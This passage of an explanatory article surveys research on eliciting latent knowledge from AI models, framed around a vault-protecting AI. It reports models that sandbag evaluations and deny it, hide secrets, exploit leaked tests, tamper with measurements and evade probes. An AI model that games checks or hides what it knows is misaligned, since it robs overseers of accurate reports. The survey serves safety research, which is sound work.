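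More reporters also mean more false alarms. If each of ten independent reporters wrongly objects to 1% of honest plans, the owner will have to reject or investigate nearly 10% of them. Christiano and colleagues think such a combination of methods might work for ordinary predictors, but they expect it to fail for large models that do their own planning or learning while computing an answer.

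## Experiments on reading knowledge from inside a model

Since 2022, researchers have tried to build reporters for real language models. Most of these researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes in a larger model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's.

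In the vault example, a probe might take the predictor's activations for a plan and output the probability that the diamond will still be on the pedestal. As with any reporter, a high score on cases that people understand doesn't show whether the probe tracks the facts or human opinion, or whether it would still work after the AI was rewarded in training for satisfying it.

### Searching for consistency

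A probe trained on statements that people have marked true or false may learn people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average activations for each ending, so that the probe wouldn't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gave the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimized the average over all questions of

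$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true. For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

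Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their tendency to favor one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after, so it could still find correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

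Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition without detecting what the model knows. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, a probe can output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are 0. In the vault, a probe for whether a person would believe that the diamond is there satisfies the condition as well as a probe for whether it is there.

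The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of each review from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

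Alice's case resembles the owner's problem because the probe reported what somebody believed. The activations still contained the reviewer's actual opinion, but less prominently. Standard methods for finding the main pattern in data made similar mistakes, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that once the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge.

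Levinstein and Herrmann also asked what would make an internal pattern a belief. A probe may find information that the model never uses, so one natural requirement is that changing the pattern should change what the model does. Some later experiments test for this.

These older studies used much weaker models than those of 2026, but the proof applies to a model of any size.

### A vault written in Python

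*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the experiment closest to the vault scenario. The methods it tests get only the kind of information the vault's owner would have. Each example comes with several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't.

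The methods receive a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some measurements are false. No labels show which of the untrusted examples are fake positives. This setup represents the situation of an owner who understands what a weak AI does in the vault but can't follow what a stronger one does.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
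|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | a list in a Python program still contains the diamond | greatest shine, greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes "Diamond" | a rock supplies the hardness, and altered code reports the shine and the name |
| Generated stories | an AI in a story reaches its profit target | what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | the AI forges the website and the records |
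| Text properties | a text meets the last condition in a list | three features that an editor would add if it did | edits for other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | a program does its task | the results of several tests | a program for adding two numbers doubles the first, and the tests only add equal numbers |

In the diamond dataset, a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the researchers can check afterwards whether the diamond is still in the list. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted ones, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The three measurements are all negative in another 35% and disagree in the remaining 15%.

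Roger and colleagues first trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of turning these predictors into detectors:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate the trusted examples from untrusted ones where the measurements disagree. In the vault, these would include nights when the camera shows a diamond but the scale under the pedestal reads zero. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the predictor to tampering that half failed.
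- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, and assumes that the fake ones will look stranger than the real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that tracks whether all measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that what remains is the outcome itself.
- Exclusion fine-tuning keeps training the predictor but leaves out the overall verdict on untrusted examples where all the measurements are positive.

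The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All the methods in the list beat the simple baselines, such as training a detector on the trusted examples alone. The paper describes these methods in one place as nearly matching a probe that had the true labels and in another as falling well short of it.

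The tampering probe let through 3.8% of the fake positives, with a threshold meant to let through 5%. At that rate, an AI that searches many plans can find some that pass.

The other datasets were harder. Probing for evidence of tampering also did best on the stories and the text properties, but scored well below the probe with true labels. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On the programs, no method beat the simplest baselines.

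One possible reason is that the last two datasets contain no botched tampering. A wrong program may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, so disagreement between the tests is poor evidence of it. Another is that the predictors for these datasets were less accurate because the measurements were hard to predict.

The method depends on botched attempts, so in the vault the owner would have fewer examples for training her probe as the AI got better at tampering. Suppose the AI tries to fake a camera, a scale and a heat sensor on 100 nights when the diamond is gone, and each fake works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The sensors will disagree on about 27 nights. If each fake works 99% of the time, they will disagree on only about 3. Roger and colleagues expect training to make an AI avoid visible inconsistencies. They suggest that people could produce examples of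 partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper carelessly in a safe environment.

This experiment best separates the truth from what people would believe, because anyone who relied on the measurements would mistake a fake positive for a real one. But the test leaves out examples where the diamond is safe and somebody has tampered with a measurement, so a detector could score well by recognizing tampering without tracking the diamond. This may not matter to an owner who wants to remove the reward for tampering, because she could penalize the tampering directly.

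The results also might not carry over to a real vault. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which hints that the model mostly found patterns in the data and made little use of its knowledge of Python. More importantly, the examples were fixed in advance, and no AI learned to produce tampering that the detector would miss. Roger and colleagues leave that test to future work and expect their simple methods to fail in some important cases.

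### Models with a secret

Researchers can also create a gap between a model's knowledge and its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used models trained to make errors in some contexts but not others. Mallen and colleagues could read the correct answer from the models' activations. Because they had arranged the errors, they could check the reading against the truth.

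In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but wouldn't decode them. The third answered questions about health or lifestyle as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing when asked. The code-following model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other two were versions of Gemma 2 9B.

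Cywiński and colleagues first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when asked to give hints about any word it liked, the first model consistently chose the secret word. They mixed the training data for the secret word and the user's gender with at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, because narrow training alone might leave such strong traces in the activations that methods for reading them would seem better than they are.

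A smaller language model then acted as an auditor, guessing each secret with help from various techniques. Some of these read the secret-keeping model's internal state, for instance by converting activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. They improved the auditor's guesses in all three settings, but the most effective techniques needed only text. The auditor could start the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. It could also have the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret.

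This is good evidence that models can reveal facts they deny when asked, but the auditors knew in advance what kind of secret to look for, and the gender question had only two possible answers. The models had learned to resist questions about their secrets, which probably left them less prepared for a reply that had already begun. A developer could add such replies to the training data.

### Reading what a model writes

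Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without a probe. METR's investigators learned much of what they know about the agents in the Hugging Face attack by reading such reasoning. If the vault's AI wrote "cover the lens first, then open the doors", a reader could learn its plan without access to its activations.

The written reasoning may leave out what the model used. Cywiński and colleagues cite cases in which models exploited leaked test cases in programming tasks without disclosing it. In another case, OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and denied it when asked. Rewarding clean reasoning could make this worse. If the owner penalized the AI whenever it wrote about the lens, the AI could avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer mentioning it.

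### A test borrowed from lie detection

Police investigators sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger physical response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies the same idea to a model's activations. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and a probe uses the activations to try to identify the option the model recognizes as correct.

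Let $x_{\text{right}}$ be the activations at the end of the correct option and $\bar x_{\text{wrong}}$ their average over the wrong options. Dingeto averages the difference over questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

$$w = \text{average of } \left(x_{\text{right}} - \bar x_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

The probe scores each option $j$ of a new question as $r_j = x_j \cdot w$ and picks the option with the highest score. Ten questions with known answers were enough to find a useful direction $w$.

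The table gives the share of questions on which the probe picked the correct answer. Chance is 0.25. The last column includes only questions the model couldn't answer.

| Model | Questions the model knew | Questions it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, locked with a password by other researchers | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
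| Gemma 2 9B, before unlearning | 0.85 | |
| The same model after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After unlearning, the probe did barely better than it did on questions the model had never been able to answer. So the method could help an evaluator tell whether a model is hiding an answer or no longer has it. But it can't show whether the model lost the knowledge or never had it, and further training can sometimes restore what unlearning seemed to remove.

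Dingeto also found that results from simpler probes can be misleading. If a question has only two options and a model always gives the wrong one, a probe can find the correct answer by reading the model's output and reversing it. One such probe scored 0.985, but it dropped to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. The multiple-choice probe passed the same test.

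There is some evidence that the models use the pattern this probe reads. Adding $w$ to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This meets the requirement that changing a belief should change behavior, although Dingeto doesn't claim that the model needs this direction to answer.

Detectors based on a model's activations didn't always outperform detectors based on its outputs. Dingeto tested how well each kind could tell whether a model was hiding an answer or didn't know it. On the password-locked model, the activation detector scored 0.89 and the output detector scored 0.85. On a model altered by a safety technique called circuit breaking, the activation detector scored 0.85 and the output detector 0.86. Combining the two detectors raised the score to 0.93 on the first model and 0.90 on the second.

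For the vault's owner, the main weakness of these experiments is their choice of questions. Most come from standard tests of knowledge, where the correct answer is also the one the test's writers believe, so a probe for "the answer an examiner would accept" would score as well as a probe for the truth. To separate the two, researchers would need questions that the examiners get wrong but whose correct answers are encoded in the model, and they would need a way to check those answers.

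The method also fails against a model trained to evade it. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly when it saw a trigger, to answer wrongly otherwise, and to give the probe nothing to detect. The probe's accuracy fell to its level on unknown questions, while the model still answered 71% of questions correctly with the trigger. Dingeto retracts an earlier claim that a fixed probe could withstand this attack, because that result came from testing on the same data used for fitting. The evasion left an unusual pattern in the activations, but a model could presumably learn to hide that too.

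A model may represent the same fact differently each time it comes up, even without any attempt at evasion. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models about the same facts in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. They used the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that can reveal unexpressed concepts that influence a model's later output. When Qwen2.5-7B got a fact right at first, it answered 83.8% of the new versions correctly if its internal representation was relatively stable and 66.3% if it wasn't. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. These results suggest that a probe fitted to one form of a question could give wrong readings on another, though Shi and colleagues didn't study concealment.

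### Telling the model how good the judge is

Developers could also try to train a model to behave as though a better judge were watching, instead of reading its activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the judge to every training example and, after training, describes to the model a better judge than any used in training. The vault's owner might label some nights "judged from one camera" and others "judged from a camera and a scale", and later tell the AI that the judge can see everything.

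In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. A label indicated $s$, the judge's suggestibility. If the values of $s$ were spread evenly, a model without the label would earn 1 point on average for either reply, so it would have no reason to contradict the user. A model with the label can learn that contradicting the user earns more when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing earns more when $s$ is above 1.

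Harris and colleagues then gave the model a label it had never seen, for a judge who couldn't be swayed at all. Averaged over nine runs, the model with this label accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. In three of the runs, the model's tendency to agree did not decrease.

In their other experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Another language model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The rating model came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the ratings.

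Harris and colleagues knew the right answers to the addition problems, so they could distinguish the truth from the user's mistaken belief. But the reward had favored the truth for part of the training, whenever $s$ was below 1, so the model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter judge. The vault's owner can reward the AI for the truth only on nights when she can find out what happened. An AI told that the judge sees everything might still act as a human simulator, and report what a person with every instrument used in its training would conclude.
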